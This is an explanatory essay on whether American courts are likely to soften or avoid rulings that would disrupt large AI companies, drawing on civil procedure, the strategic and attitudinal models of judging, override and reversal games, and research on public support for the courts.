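# Will Courts Avoid Disruptive Rulings Against Entrenched AI Industries?

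## The question and the legal terms it needs

A court in the United States can order a company to pay for harm it caused, change a product, sell a division, or stop an activity altogether. The burden of such an order usually falls on the company and its owners, but when the company is very large, it also falls on customers, lenders, suppliers and government agencies that had no part in the lawsuit, and judges know this. Political scientists have studied for decades whether judges limit their rulings when they expect trouble from outside the courtroom. The question arises again with companies that build and sell artificial intelligence (AI), because they face more and more lawsuits while the American economy increasingly depends on them.

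*Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, by Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend (2026), states the prediction most plainly. Many legal questions about AI are open, meaning a competent judge could write a plausible opinion either way. Lawsuits take years to answer them, and meanwhile companies invest and customers arrange their work around the products, assuming the products are lawful. Lawyers use the term "reliance interests" for what people stand to lose if such an assumption fails. Wilf-Townsend argues that by the time a judge reaches the question, the reliance interests on one side are so heavy that few judges would use their discretion to "burn it all down". The argument is based on incentives, not a count of rulings. Wilf-Townsend leans toward the companies' side on the largest copyright question, so the prediction doesn't come from someone who wants them to lose.

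Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft have told investors to expect a combined $720 billion to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is nearly three times the level of two years ago, and the purpose is to build infrastructure for AI, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Based on the companies' plans as of May, Wilf-Townsend calculated that their spending would rank 25th in the world if it were a national economy, between Sweden and Argentina. Revenue from customers is also growing at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It was running at $4 billion a year in mid-2025 and at nearly $20 billion a year by the end of March 2026.

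### The path of a civil case

A civil case begins when a plaintiff, the party alleging a wrong, files a complaint against a defendant. According to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, the federal judiciary's public overview, the complaint describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it, shows that the court has power over the dispute and asks for relief. Many people with similar claims can sue together in a class action, which makes it worthwhile to pursue harms too small for anyone to sue over alone.

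The defendant usually has 21 days to respond. One response is a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case at once, for instance because the law does not recognize the kind of claim the plaintiff is making. At this stage, the judge can dismiss a claim that stretches an old statute to cover a new product, before either side has handed over any documents. If the case survives, the two sides enter discovery, in which they exchange documents and question each other's witnesses under oath. Discovery can last for years. The copyright suit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 had passed 1,300 docket entries by May 2026, with no trial expected soon.

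After discovery, and sometimes before, either side can ask for summary judgment. The judge grants it when no dispute of fact needs a trial and the law clearly favors one side. Otherwise the case goes to trial, before a jury or a judge alone. The plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than in criminal cases.

A trial answers two separate questions. Liability is the finding that the defendant broke the law or owes for a harm. Remedy is what the court orders as a result. A jury normally decides first whether the defendant is responsible and then how much it must pay. U.S. Courts, in its guide for journalists, lists three main forms of relief:

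- a declaration, which states the parties' rights and orders nothing;
- money, which may compensate the plaintiff, punish the defendant, or (under some statutes) triple the actual loss;
- an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it.

A judge can issue a preliminary injunction early in a case, and it may stay in force until the trial is over. A permanent injunction follows a win at trial. Injunctions can be structural, meaning that the company must sell or separate parts of itself, or behavioral, meaning that it must change how it acts without a change in ownership. Judges decide on injunctions without a jury. This matters for the question of avoidance because a judge, unlike a juror, will hear later cases, has a reputation to keep, and knows that other judges will review the order.

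The losing side can appeal to a court of appeals, where a panel of judges, usually three, looks for legal errors and seldom reconsiders the facts. The next level is the Supreme Court, which chooses its cases and hears one only if at least four of the nine justices agree. During an appeal, a judge may grant a stay, which suspends the order being appealed.

The vast majority of federal civil cases end before trial, according to U.S. Courts, because a judge resolves them or the parties settle, meaning they agree on terms and drop the dispute. Judges often press the parties to settle. The terms frequently stay secret, and a settlement leaves the legal question open for the next plaintiff.

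### Disruptive rulings and entrenched industries

A disruptive ruling is a judgment that would stop, break up, bankrupt or force the redesign of a major company or industry. The size of an award doesn't reliably show whether a ruling is disruptive. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion on capital in 2026 (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*), so a $2 billion award against it would be less than one percent of that. The same award could bankrupt a start-up. An injunction can be far more disruptive even if it awards no money. Wilf-Townsend doubts that it would remain feasible to build language models the present way if a court forbade companies to train them on copyrighted text without permission.

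An industry is entrenched when many users, investors, other firms or the state depend on it, so that restricting it would harm them. These groups depend on AI companies in different ways, so it helps to consider them separately.

Users depend on a service when they would struggle to replace it, so heavy use alone is a weak sign of dependence. If a business can switch from one company's model to a rival's within a week, a ruling that shuts down the first company does the business little harm. But a ruling against a method that every company uses would leave it with no rival to switch to. AI users therefore depend more on the industry than on any one company, at least while several companies sell similar models.

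Investors depend on AI through shares and, increasingly, through debt. The US Federal Reserve examined this exposure in its November 2026 financial stability report. Seven companies have about $3 trillion in AI leases, contracts and guarantees that do not appear as debt on their balance sheets, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. Borrowing for advanced computing accounted for about 31 percent of the bonds that highly rated non-financial companies issued in 2026, up from under 6 percent in 2023, according to a Chinese summary of the Fed's findings by 樊 (2026), *美联储重磅报告*. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The bank figure covers large technology firms and utilities as well as data-center developers, and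 it measures the amount at stake, which is well above any likely loss.

Chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers have also invested in one another, so harm to one can spread to the rest. In August 2026 Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether AI was becoming too big to fail, the phrase officials used for banks in the 2008 crisis. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming ‘too big to fail’*, read the remark as a notable escalation in official tone. But a judge could take some comfort from the fact that no one proposed a rescue when disappointing earnings cost Alphabet $500 billion of value in a single day in October.

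The state is a customer of AI companies and depends on them. Yu and Hutson (2026) note in *Visible to the Court* that recent executive orders told federal agencies to adopt AI faster. The government still sometimes acts against these companies, as when the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026 and the company sued. When the state dislikes a ruling, it has options that no other dependent party has. It can file its views with the court, and Congress can change the statute.

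Users and investors depend on AI companies in different ways, so different remedies threaten them. Users lose most from an injunction that shuts down a service, and may barely notice a damages award or a change of owner. Any of these can hurt investors. If judges worry mainly about users, they are likely to resist ordering shutdowns but award damages fairly freely. If they worry about investors, they are likely to reduce very large awards as well.

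### The forms avoidance can take

Avoidance means that a court reaches a milder result than it otherwise would because it expects disruption or backlash. The term does not imply wrongdoing, since several legal rules require judges to weigh the harm an order would do, and a judge who does so openly is following the law. The term covers both that judge and one who acts on the same concern but leaves it out of the written opinion.

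The most complete form of avoidance is a finding of no liability, which ends the case and, if an appeals court endorses it, protects every company in the same position. A less sweeping option is a narrow ruling. A judge might hold that a company broke the law by downloading files from a pirate site, without deciding whether it may train a model on files it obtained lawfully. The plaintiff wins something, and the company's main business continues. A judge can also find the company fully liable but order a mild remedy, such as a modest payment or a promise of better conduct when the plaintiff had asked for a breakup.

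Delay requires no ruling, and Wilf-Townsend gives it the most weight. In his account judges need not intend it, because novel cases are hard and careful judges want more facts and expert testimony. But each month of delay adds to the investment that a later ruling would threaten, so delay can be a way to avoid a hard decision and can also lead to further avoidance. Delay can hurt AI companies too, since a hospital that cannot tell who would be liable for an AI system's mistake may decide not to buy the system. A stay has a similar effect after the plaintiff has won, because it suspends the order during the appeal. In a fast-moving market, the product may be gone by the time the order takes effect.

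Courts can also avoid disruptive rulings less openly. Epstein and Knight's *Strategic Accounts of Judging* cites work by other political scientists on how judges who expect resistance may write deliberately vague opinions. The Supreme Court can also decline to hear a case. Wilf-Townsend expects it to avoid AI cases for as long as it can, unless a lower court endangers the industry's finances or the appeals courts split on an important question.

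### Why a mild ruling is hard to read

Suppose that a job applicant sues the maker of a widely used AI hiring tool for discrimination, and the judge dismisses the case. The dismissal could have any of four explanations. The law may be weak, perhaps because the statute covers employers but not the companies that sell them software. The evidence may be weak, if the applicant cannot show that the tool, and not a human recruiter, rejected her. The judge may hold views that make discrimination suits hard to win against any defendant. Or the judge may have let the same claim proceed against a small vendor but dismissed this one because thousands of employers use the tool.

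Weak law, rather than judicial avoidance, could well explain why AI companies escape liability. Yu and Hutson, with two colleagues, reviewed 559 federal opinions from 2006 to April 2026 in which AI was central to the dispute. The number of such cases has more than doubled since 2023, and corporations made up about 77 percent of defendants, excluding cases about litigants' own use of AI in court. Judges mostly applied doctrines older than the technology. The opinions matched poorly with a public database of AI incidents, and the team concluded that outcomes depend less on where AI has caused harm than on which harms existing statutes recognize. If so, a company can escape liability without any judge considering its size. The study cannot rule out avoidance, however, because the team sorted defendants by type (corporation, individual, government body) and not by size.

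Judges' own views probably explain less in AI cases than elsewhere. Epstein and Knight report that ideology weighs heavily in the Supreme Court and less in the lower courts, where AI cases begin. Wilf-Townsend adds that the justices are unlikely to hold strong ideological commitments on how intellectual property law applies to AI. But Epstein and Knight also list reputation, promotion, income and leisure among judges' motives, and a judge might choose narrow grounds because a narrow opinion is less work.

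The deeper problem is that two different motives can produce the same conduct, which Epstein and Knight call behavioral equivalence. In their example, the Supreme Court tends to move with public opinion. Scholars who favor the strategic model (the theory that judges pursue their goals while anticipating how others will react) say that the justices bend because they need public support. But the justices also live through the same events as everyone else. As the judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in 1921, the great tides that carry other people "do not turn aside in their course and pass the judges by". A judge who fears the backlash from an anti-AI ruling and a judge who sincerely thinks AI valuable may likewise write identical opinions. Epstein and Knight also warn against inferring a judge's goal from the judge's conduct, since any ruling would then confirm the theory. Anyone who claims that a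 court avoided a ruling therefore has to specify in advance what the court would have done with a smaller defendant.

Three kinds of evidence can help, and the rival explanations predict different things about each.

| Explanation | Reasons the judge gives | Similar claims against small defendants | Outcomes as the industry grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak law | A statute or precedent that other courts read the same way | Also fail | Stay the same until the law changes |
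| Weak evidence | Specific gaps in the proof | Fail where the proof has the same gaps | Improve for plaintiffs as they gather better proof |
| Judge's own views | Match the judge's record in other cases | Fail before the same judge, may succeed before others | Shift when the judges change |
| Avoidance | Mention disruption, or sidestep the central issue | Succeed more often | Grow milder |

None of these tests is conclusive. A judge who writes that an order would harm millions of users has given direct evidence, but a judge who doesn't mention such harm may still have been influenced by it and rested the decision on the statute to avoid looking timid. Large defendants hire better lawyers and can settle the strongest claims before any ruling, so they may do better in published opinions even if judges never avoid disruptive rulings. Outcomes can also become milder over time because of precedent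 rather than the industry's growth. If an appeals court decides an early case for an AI company on the merits, later judges must follow it.

Cases that reach the remedy stage allow a better comparison because the court has already found a violation, so doubts about the law and about proof of the wrong have mostly been settled. A judge who finds a grave violation but orders only a limited remedy has to explain the gap in writing. Even then, the limited remedy may have other explanations. The plaintiff may have failed to show that a drastic order would cure the harm, or the judge may dislike drastic orders against anyone. The sample is also skewed, because a judge who wants to avoid a disruptive remedy can find no liability, and that case never reaches the remedy stage.

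## How judges act when they expect reversal, override or defiance

When a judge rules against a powerful company, a higher court can reverse the ruling, Congress can override it with a new statute, and whoever has to carry it out can refuse. If judges anticipate these responses and soften their rulings to avoid them, a large AI company could benefit even when the judge has no sympathy for it. The evidence that judges anticipate these responses is stronger for some responses than for others, and it varies with the level of court.

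### Two theories of judging

The strategic model of judging has three parts. Judges act to reach goals. Their success depends on other people, so they have to consider how colleagues, higher courts, politicians and the public will respond. And institutions, meaning formal rules and informal customs, structure these dealings. If the losing side can appeal, for instance, a trial judge has to consider how the higher court will react. A strategic judge will therefore sometimes sign a ruling she dislikes because the one she prefers would not last. Epstein and Knight set out this account in a 1998 book on the Supreme Court, and *The Strategic Analysis of Judicial Behavior* (Epstein and Weinshall, 2021) surveys how scholars have since applied it to courts around the world.

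The attitudinal model leaves out this calculation. Its best-known advocates, Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth, hold that Supreme Court justices vote according to their ideological attitudes toward the facts of a case. They wrote of one chief justice that "Rehnquist voted the way he does because he was extremely conservative". Institutions matter in this model only because they leave justices free to vote this way. Justices serve for life, no higher court can reverse them, and they choose most of their cases. A federal trial judge also serves for life but can be reversed by a court of appeals and must take the cases that come in, so the model was never really a theory of trial judges.

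The theories also differ over what judges want. The attitudinal model assumes that judges pursue only policy goals, while the strategic model lets researchers posit any goal. Epstein and Weinshall group the possibilities into policy goals, personal goals such as promotion, and institutional goals such as protecting the court's authority. Epstein and Knight treated policy as paramount in 1998 but later wrote that they had been at least partly wrong. Personal goals could matter more in AI cases than they first appear to. Appeals judges with a realistic chance of reaching the Supreme Court tend to vote with the president who could promote them, according to research that Epstein and Weinshall cite. These judges therefore have a reason to care about the president's view of the AI industry.

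All sides in this dispute accept that ideology matters. Segal and a co-author found a correlation of about 0.8 between justices' attitudes and their overall voting in civil liberties cases. In *The Pervasive Influence of Ideology at the Federal Circuit Courts*, Cohen (2023) analyzed about 670,000 appeals court cases from 1985 to 2020 and found that the party of the president who nominated the judges helped to predict outcomes in all six categories of case studied. In *Political Appointments and Outcomes in Federal District Courts*, Hübert and Copus (2021) compared the outcomes of about 70,000 civil rights suits by the trial judge assigned. Republican appointees dismissed more cases and saw fewer settle, which favored defendants by around 5 percentage points. The study found an effect of similar size in a sample of appeals, which casts doubt on the usual view that politics matters less in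 lower courts. Still, a 5-point gap leaves much for other factors to explain.

### The override game

In 1990 Rafael Gely and Pablo Spiller modeled the threat of override as a formal game, and William Eskridge and others soon developed related versions. Suppose a federal statute is unclear about how heavily it restricts AI companies, and its possible readings are scored from 0, which puts no burden on the companies, to 100, which prohibits their products. The court's favorite score is 90, the House's is 40, the Senate's is 55 and the president's is 20. Each likes a reading less the further it is from that favorite.

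The court moves first, and its ruling becomes the law. The House, the Senate and the president can then replace it with a new statute, but only if all three agree. (The example leaves out Congress's power to override a veto with two-thirds of both chambers.) We can find the court's best move by working backward from the last step.

If a court rules at 45, the president and the House would like a lower number, but the Senate wants 55 and blocks any decrease. The president and the House block any increase, so the ruling stands. The same holds for every ruling from 20 to 55, because a higher number moves the law away from the president and a lower one moves it away from the Senate. Spiller and Gely call this range the contract set.

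Now suppose the court rules 90, as it would like to. All three politicians prefer something lower, so they negotiate a statute between 20 and 55. Ruling 60 also fails, because the Senate will accept any statute closer to 55 than 60 is, and the replacement lands between 50 and 55. The court never gets more than 55 by overshooting and may get much less, so it rules 55 and Congress does nothing.

| Positions | Rulings that survive | Ruling by a court that wants 90 |
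|---|---|---|
| House 40, Senate 55, president 20 | 20 to 55 | 55 |
| Senate moves to 85 | 20 to 85 | 85 |
| Senate moves to 95 | 20 to 95 | 90 |
| Senate at 55, and a statute costs each player 10 | 10 to 65 | 65 |

Legislative deadlock frees the court because any ruling between the politicians' lowest and highest preferred points is safe from override. When the Senate moves to 85, the court gains 30 points of freedom, even though the House and the president have not moved. When the Senate reaches 95, the threat of override disappears and the court rules exactly as it wishes. The attitudinal model is correct in this case, so Spiller and Gely (2007), in *Strategic Judicial Decision Making*, treat it as the special case of a court that always sits within the political mainstream.

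The cost in the last row stands for the time, staff and political favors needed to pass a statute. If the court rules at 65, the Senate can gain at most 10 points by returning the law to 55. That gain only equals the cost, so the Senate leaves the ruling alone, but it would act against a ruling of 66. This suggests one way an entrenched industry could benefit from the threat of an override without winning a vote. If its lobbyists draft the bill and assemble the supporters, they lower the cost, and a court that foresees this moves its ruling from 65 toward 55.

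The threat of override doesn't always favor companies. With the original numbers, a court that wanted 5 would have to rule 20, since anything lower would provoke a stricter statute. The game predicts mild treatment of AI companies only where the court is stricter than all the politicians whose consent a statute needs.

It also implies that overrides should be scarce, since a court that correctly predicts how Congress will react would avoid provoking one. So scarcity alone can't show that judges ignore Congress. Courts do sometimes misjudge Congress, or decide that a ruling is worth the risk of an override. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 overrode several Supreme Court rulings on job discrimination, and Selmi (2012) argues that the Court then adopted a strategically sophisticated approach to interpretation, quite different from its earlier one.

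The game has two limits in AI cases. It assumes that everyone knows everyone else's position, which is doubtful when members of Congress have not decided what they think about a new technology. It also covers only statutes. Congress cannot, at least in principle, undo a reading of the Constitution by ordinary legislation, and many injury claims against AI companies rest on state law, which a state legislature can change or Congress can displace.

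### Tests of whether justices bend to Congress

*Separation-of-Powers Games in the Positive Theory of Congress and Courts* (Segal 1997) tested two models on the votes of Supreme Court justices in statutory cases from 1947 to 1992. The attitudinal model predicts that justices vote sincerely, for the side they favor, while the separation-of-powers model predicts that they move toward Congress's position when Congress could override them. Some tests showed signs of the second pattern, but most did not, and the direct comparisons all favored the attitudinal model. Segal concluded that justices overwhelmingly vote sincerely, and that this is rational because Congress so rarely constrains them.

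Spiller and Gely object to the kind of statistics that such tests often use. In the example above, moving the House from 40 to 50 changes nothing, moving the Senate from 55 to 65 shifts the ruling by 10, and moving the Senate further once it has passed 90 changes nothing. A regression that gives every movement in Congress the same average effect can therefore miss a real constraint. Spiller and two co-authors reanalyzed Segal's data in 2003 with a model that separates these cases. They found that Congress often, though not always, constrains the Court, and that the Court seems to respond when it does. How often Congress constrained the Court varied considerably over time. Segal's side has conceded some ground, writing that it should hardly surprise anyone that institutional structures matter. The remaining disagreement is largely about how often the Court is outside the safe range, which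 depends on who sits in Congress.

Research on constitutional cases has produced a clearer result. Segal, Westerland and Lindquist (2011), in *Congress, the Supreme Court, and Judicial Review*, asked whether the Court hesitates to strike down federal laws that the current Congress supports. They estimated that support from the original roll-call votes on each law and scores for members' ideology. They then distinguished between two possible reasons for caution, fear that Congress will undo the particular decision and fear that Congress will attack the Court itself.

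The study found no evidence of the first fear. But the Court became substantially less likely to strike down a law as the ideological gap between the median justice and the nearer chamber of Congress widened, as Lee Epstein noted in a review for Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. Congress can cut the courts' budget, remove kinds of cases from their jurisdiction or impeach judges. It almost never does, but its members introduced more than 900 proposals to curb the courts between 1877 and 2008, by a count that Epstein and Knight cite. Epstein had long argued against Segal that justices act strategically, and was somewhat pleased that Segal's own team had produced the evidence.

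In AI litigation, this form of caution may well hurt the companies. AI companies usually bring the challenges to AI laws, for example on free speech grounds, and justices who want to avoid a fight with Congress would uphold those laws.

### Defiance

Courts have no army or budget of their own to enforce their decisions, so when they rule against a government, they rely on it to comply. Georg Vanberg, who studied Germany's constitutional court, argued that politicians consider how much voter support they would lose by defying a court, so they are more likely to obey a popular one. With Jeffrey Staton, Vanberg then explained why judges sometimes choose to write vaguely. A clear order makes disobedience easy to spot and therefore more politically damaging, so a court that expects cooperation writes clearly. But if officials are determined to resist, a vague order hides the court's weakness,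 which a clear one would expose.

Courts can also concede on substance. In a model from *The determinants of judicial review* (Schroeder 2017), a government obeys a ruling only if it would lose less by obeying than from the public backlash against defiance. Suppose, on the same scale, that an agency wants 20 for its own use of AI, the court wants 90, and open defiance would hurt the agency as much as a 30-point move from its preference. The agency will obey any ruling up to 50 and ignore anything higher, so a ruling of 50 would move it to 50, while a ruling of 90 would leave it at 20.

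In Schroeder's model, the court does not always make the obvious choice of 50, because conceding can also hurt it. Lawyers and journalists notice when a ruling strays from what the court's legal reasoning would demand, and they are more likely to notice a larger concession. A court that looks political loses some of the public support that deters the government from defying it. So where the gap is wide and the government risks little by defying the court, the court stands firm and accepts that the government may ignore it. Schroeder's example is *INS v. Chadha* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which let Congress control executive decisions without passing a law. The majority declined the narrower grounds Justice Powell had offered, and over the next decade Congress put legislative vetoes into more than 200 new statutes.

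In *The Semiconstrained Court* (2014), Hall tested whether fear of defiance shapes votes on the Supreme Court. He distinguished "vertical" cases, on criminal law and civil liability, from "lateral" cases, which include most others, such as those on schools or government agencies. Lower courts implement vertical rulings and overwhelmingly follow the Supreme Court, while elected officials and their agents implement lateral ones. If justices fear defiance, public opinion and Congress should sway them more in lateral cases. Hall modeled how the public mood and congressional ideology relate to the ideological direction of the justices' votes and to their votes to strike down federal statutes. Outside pressure had its strongest effect in important lateral cases. The justices were much freer in vertical cases and in cases too minor to draw attention. In a shorter account of the same work, *The Supreme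 Court is constrained by public opinion* (2015), Hall stresses that constraint matters in only a small part of the Court's caseload.

Suits against AI companies over injuries, copyright or fraud fall on the vertical side. A private company with American customers and bank accounts cannot easily refuse a judgment, because a court can order the seizure of its property and fine it for contempt until it obeys. The company can comply grudgingly with a behavioral remedy and force the judge to supervise it for years, but this burdens the court without much threatening its authority. Defiance becomes a realistic concern when the state is the defendant, as in a suit over an agency's use of AI in welfare decisions or policing. In most suits against private firms, judges have more reason to think about reversal and override.

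### Reversal by a higher court

How much a judge fears reversal depends on how likely it is and how much she would lose. Suppose a trial judge wants a ruling of 90 on the same scale, and the appeals court will uphold anything up to 60 but would replace a ruling of 90 with 30. If she rules 60, she ends up 30 points from her preferred outcome for certain. If she rules 90, she ends up 60 points away if the appeals court reverses her and gets everything she wants if it doesn't. Ruling 90 is the better choice when the chance of reversal is below one half. If the chance is three in four, she rules 60. If it is one in a hundred, her expected loss from ruling 90 is less than one point, so she rules 90.

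*Strategic Anticipation and the Hierarchy of Justice in U.S. District Courts* (Randazzo 2008) examined whether trial judges anticipate how appeals courts will respond, using a sample of cases from 1925 to 1996 that were later reviewed on appeal. When judges expected a negative response, the influence of their own ideology fell by about half. This held in civil liberties cases and in economic cases, the category closest to most AI suits, but not in criminal cases. The effect appears in a statistical model that builds anticipation into its structure, but not with conventional methods. Those methods may be too crude to detect it, or the result may depend partly on the model. The sample also excludes cases that settled or were not appealed.

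Olson and Rivero (2022), in *Appellate Court Influence over District Courts in the United States*, used a different method, which makes the finding easier to believe. They tracked how trial judges' decisions in politically charged cases changed with the membership of the appeals court above them, accounting for stable differences between courts and for trends that affected all courts at once. Trial judges moved in the direction of their appeals court, and moved more where appeals judges reviewed and reversed more often. They also tested whether trial judges were trying to save themselves work or seeking promotion, and found no evidence of either.

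Bowie and Songer (2009), in *Assessing the Applicability of Strategic Theory to Explain Decision Making*, interviewed 28 judges of the federal courts of appeals and analyzed their courts' decisions. The judges said almost unanimously that neither they nor their colleagues adjusted rulings to avoid reversal by the Supreme Court. They had little sense of which cases the Court would take, and they didn't think reversal was serious enough to worry about. Using only what a judge would know when deciding a case, Bowie and Songer estimated that the chance of review and reversal was tiny in all but a handful of cases. They concluded that strategic theory does not help to explain how appeals judges decide most cases.

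Interviews have a weakness here, since few judges would admit to trimming a ruling out of fear. But the estimated probabilities don't depend on what the judges said, and they match the arithmetic above. The judges interviewed spoke freely about bargaining with each other, and one described sending a colleague a long memo that morning, offering to join an opinion if the colleague restructured it. Hinkle (2016), in *Strategic Anticipation of En Banc Review in the US Courts of Appeals*, also found some evidence that three-judge panels take account of the views of the full court, which can rehear a panel's case, when they choose how to treat precedents.

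A ruling that threatened the AI industry would be one of the few that Bowie and Songer set aside. Any appeals judge could predict that the Supreme Court would be asked to step in, and Wilf-Townsend expects the Court to step in if a lower court endangers the industry's finances. Review is very unlikely in an ordinary contract dispute, but in such a case it could be likely enough for an appeals judge to behave more like a trial judge.

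### The possibility that judges simply favor business

AI companies might also win because judges favor businesses in general. That would produce mild rulings even if judges did not fear disruption, so it needs separate evidence. Over most of the postwar period, businesses fared worse in the Supreme Court than the average litigant. *How Business Fares in the Supreme Court* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2013) covers the 1,759 cases from the 1946 to 2011 terms with a business on exactly one side. Businesses won 38 percent of them. They won 52 percent of the cases they brought to the Court after losing below, compared with 63 percent for other petitioners, and 27 percent of the cases in which the other side petitioned, compared with 37 percent for other respondents.

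Epstein and Gulati (2022), in *A Century of Business in the Supreme Court, 1920–2020*, extended the count to 4,070 cases. Business won 41 percent of them overall, but the rate varied widely by chief justice.

| Chief justice | Terms | Cases | Business won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taft | 1921–29 | 677 | 47% |
| Hughes | 1929–40 | 775 | 35% |
| Stone | 1941–45 | 319 | 31% |
| Vinson | 1946–52 | 297 | 37% |
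| Warren | 1953–68 | 530 | 29% |
| Burger | 1969–85 | 643 | 43% |
| Rehnquist | 1986–2004 | 479 | 48% |
| Roberts | 2005–20 | 273 | 63% |

According to Axios' *The most pro-business Supreme Court ever* (2022), the Roberts Court is the first in a century to rule for business more often than not, and it did so 83 percent of the time in its 2020 term. A Republican majority explains only part of this. *When It Comes to Business, the Right and Left Sides of the Court Agree* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2017) found that the liberal justices on the Roberts Court were less friendly to business than their conservative colleagues but friendlier than earlier Democratic appointees. Epstein and Gulati add that the government's own lawyers, under presidents of both parties, have backed business far more than they used to, and that businesses have disproportionately hired the small group of lawyers who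 specialize in arguing before the Court.

The win rates can't show whether the justices sincerely favor business or are responding to an elected government that has become friendlier to business. Both studies also count any win for the business party as a win for business, so a small generic-drug maker's loss to a regulator counts as a defeat for business even if large drug companies welcome the ruling. The mix of cases also changes between eras, because the Court chooses its cases and litigants adapt to the Court they face.

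The most important gap for AI is that Epstein and Gulati's win rates leave out 686 cases with a business on both sides. The New York Times' suit against OpenAI and Microsoft also has businesses on both sides. A general sympathy for business would help an AI company against an injured user, a worker or a regulator, but it gives no reason to expect judges to favor an AI company over a newspaper or a record label.

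### What each theory predicts for a trial judge

In a hypothetical case, users sue the maker of a popular chatbot, claiming that its design harmed them, and ask the court to order the product withdrawn until the company redesigns it. The judge thinks the users are right and would grant the order if she did not expect reversal, override or defiance.

If the judge's own attitudes decide the matter, she grants the users' request. A judge with other views would refuse it, so the result would depend on who was assigned the case. It should not change if the company were ten times larger or if the president appointed new judges to the court above. A pro-business judge would be harder for the users to persuade, but no harder than in a suit against a small software firm.

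If she expects reversal, the appeals court becomes the main influence on her ruling. If that court is skeptical, she might award damages, or order a warning and parental controls, instead of ordering the product withdrawn. Appeals judges seldom reconsider facts, so to protect her ruling she has good reason to rest it on detailed findings about this product and to avoid a new legal theory that would reach the whole industry. Her reputation also matters. *Appellate Court Supervision in the Federal Judiciary*, a study by Haire, Lindquist and Songer of civil rights appeals from 1971 to 1999, found that appeals courts were more likely to uphold a trial ruling that ran against the trial judge's own leanings. A judge with a record of siding with companies could therefore order more against the chatbot maker than a known critic of the industry could.

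Override should hardly worry a trial judge directly, because her reading of a statute binds no other court and Congress has little reason to act before the appeals are over. The threat affects her indirectly if the Supreme Court has adjusted its rulings to avoid override and she follows them. Defiance should worry her even less, unless a government agency runs the chatbot.

Judges who fear reversal may treat large defendants more mildly even if they aren't worried about the economy, because a rich company appeals every serious loss and a small one often can't afford to. Comparing AI giants with start-ups therefore wouldn't separate fear of reversal from concern about disruption. It would be better to compare AI giants with defendants that are just as rich and as quick to appeal, but whose products customers could easily do without.

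## Public support for courts and unpopular economic rulings

Judges have reason to care what voters think of them because politicians risk losing votes when they defy or attack a popular court. Alexander Hamilton gave the usual explanation in 1788, when he wrote that the judiciary has no influence over "either the sword or the purse". Epstein and Knight, in *Efficacious judging on apex courts*, argue that public confidence widens the range of rulings politicians will tolerate.

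Fear of economic disruption gives judges a reason to go easy on AI companies, but if the public distrusts those companies, fear of losing public confidence may give judges a reason to be strict.

### Diffuse and specific support

In 1965 the political scientist David Easton distinguished two attitudes people can hold toward an institution. Specific support is satisfaction with what the institution does, such as a court's latest ruling. Diffuse support is loyalty to the institution itself, which Easton compared to a reservoir of good will that lasts through decisions people dislike. Someone who detests a ruling but would oppose any plan to weaken the court that issued it has little specific support for the court but strong diffuse support.

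In 1992, Gregory Caldeira and James Gibson measured diffuse support for the Supreme Court by asking people about changes to the Court instead of its decisions. Surveys of this kind ask, for example, whether it would be better to do away with the Court if it kept making decisions that most people disagreed with. Respondents who reject such changes score high on diffuse support. Polls that ask whether the Court is doing a good job mostly measure specific support, so a fall in approval doesn't by itself show that voters would let Congress weaken the Court.

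Scholars long held that diffuse support for the Supreme Court was stable and had little to do with whether people shared the Court's politics. Bartels and Johnston (2013) disputed this in *On the Ideological Foundations of Supreme Court Legitimacy in the American Public*. Earlier work had assumed that everyone saw the Court as conservative, when some people saw it as moderate or even liberal. Bartels and Johnston compared each person's own views with that person's perception of the Court and found much lower support for the institution among people who disagreed with it ideologically. In a survey experiment, displeasure with a single ruling also lowered support.

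Gibson and Nelson (2015) replied in *Is the U.S. Supreme Court's Legitimacy Grounded in Performance Satisfaction and Ideology?* that the link looked weak in a national sample with better measures of legitimacy. A year earlier, they had described the Court's legitimacy as "reasonably secure". But Gibson later found that the 2022 *Dobbs* decision, which ended the constitutional right to abortion, had cut institutional support by an unusual amount. So this support can fall, at least after a ruling that millions of people follow closely and feel strongly about. A ruling on how copyright applies to AI training would probably not get that reaction, but one that switched off a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might.

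### Whether rulings follow public opinion

For *The Separation of Powers, Court Curbing, and Judicial Legitimacy* (2009), Clark interviewed three Supreme Court justices and ten former law clerks. One justice said that when public interest in a case is high, "we have to be careful not to reach too far". Another thought that Congress, especially the House, sensed the public's mood better than the Court did. Clark built on that remark with a formal model in which justices treat attacks from Congress as information about how much public support the Court has left.

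In the model, the Court can rule as it likes or hold back. Holding back is worth 0. Ruling as it likes is worth +10 if the public and officials accept the decision and −10 if they reject it. If the chance of rejection is 30 percent, ruling as it likes is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average, so the Court does so. If an attack from Congress persuades the justices that the chance is 60 percent, the average falls to −2 and they hold back. The Court holds back whenever the justices think rejection is more likely than acceptance. An attack can have this effect even if Congress passes nothing and holds no hearing.

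But members of Congress also have reasons to bluff. Suppose they gain 5 points with voters when their stance toward the Court matches the public's and lose 5 when it doesn't, and they gain 3 points if the Court holds back and lose 3 if it doesn't. When the Court is popular, staying quiet gives them 5 − 3 = 2 points and a false attack that scares the Court gives them 3 − 5 = −2, so they stay quiet. If the policy is worth 7 points to them instead of 3, staying quiet gives them −2 and a false attack gives them 2, so they attack. Justices should therefore take an attack more seriously when it comes from politicians who usually agree with them.

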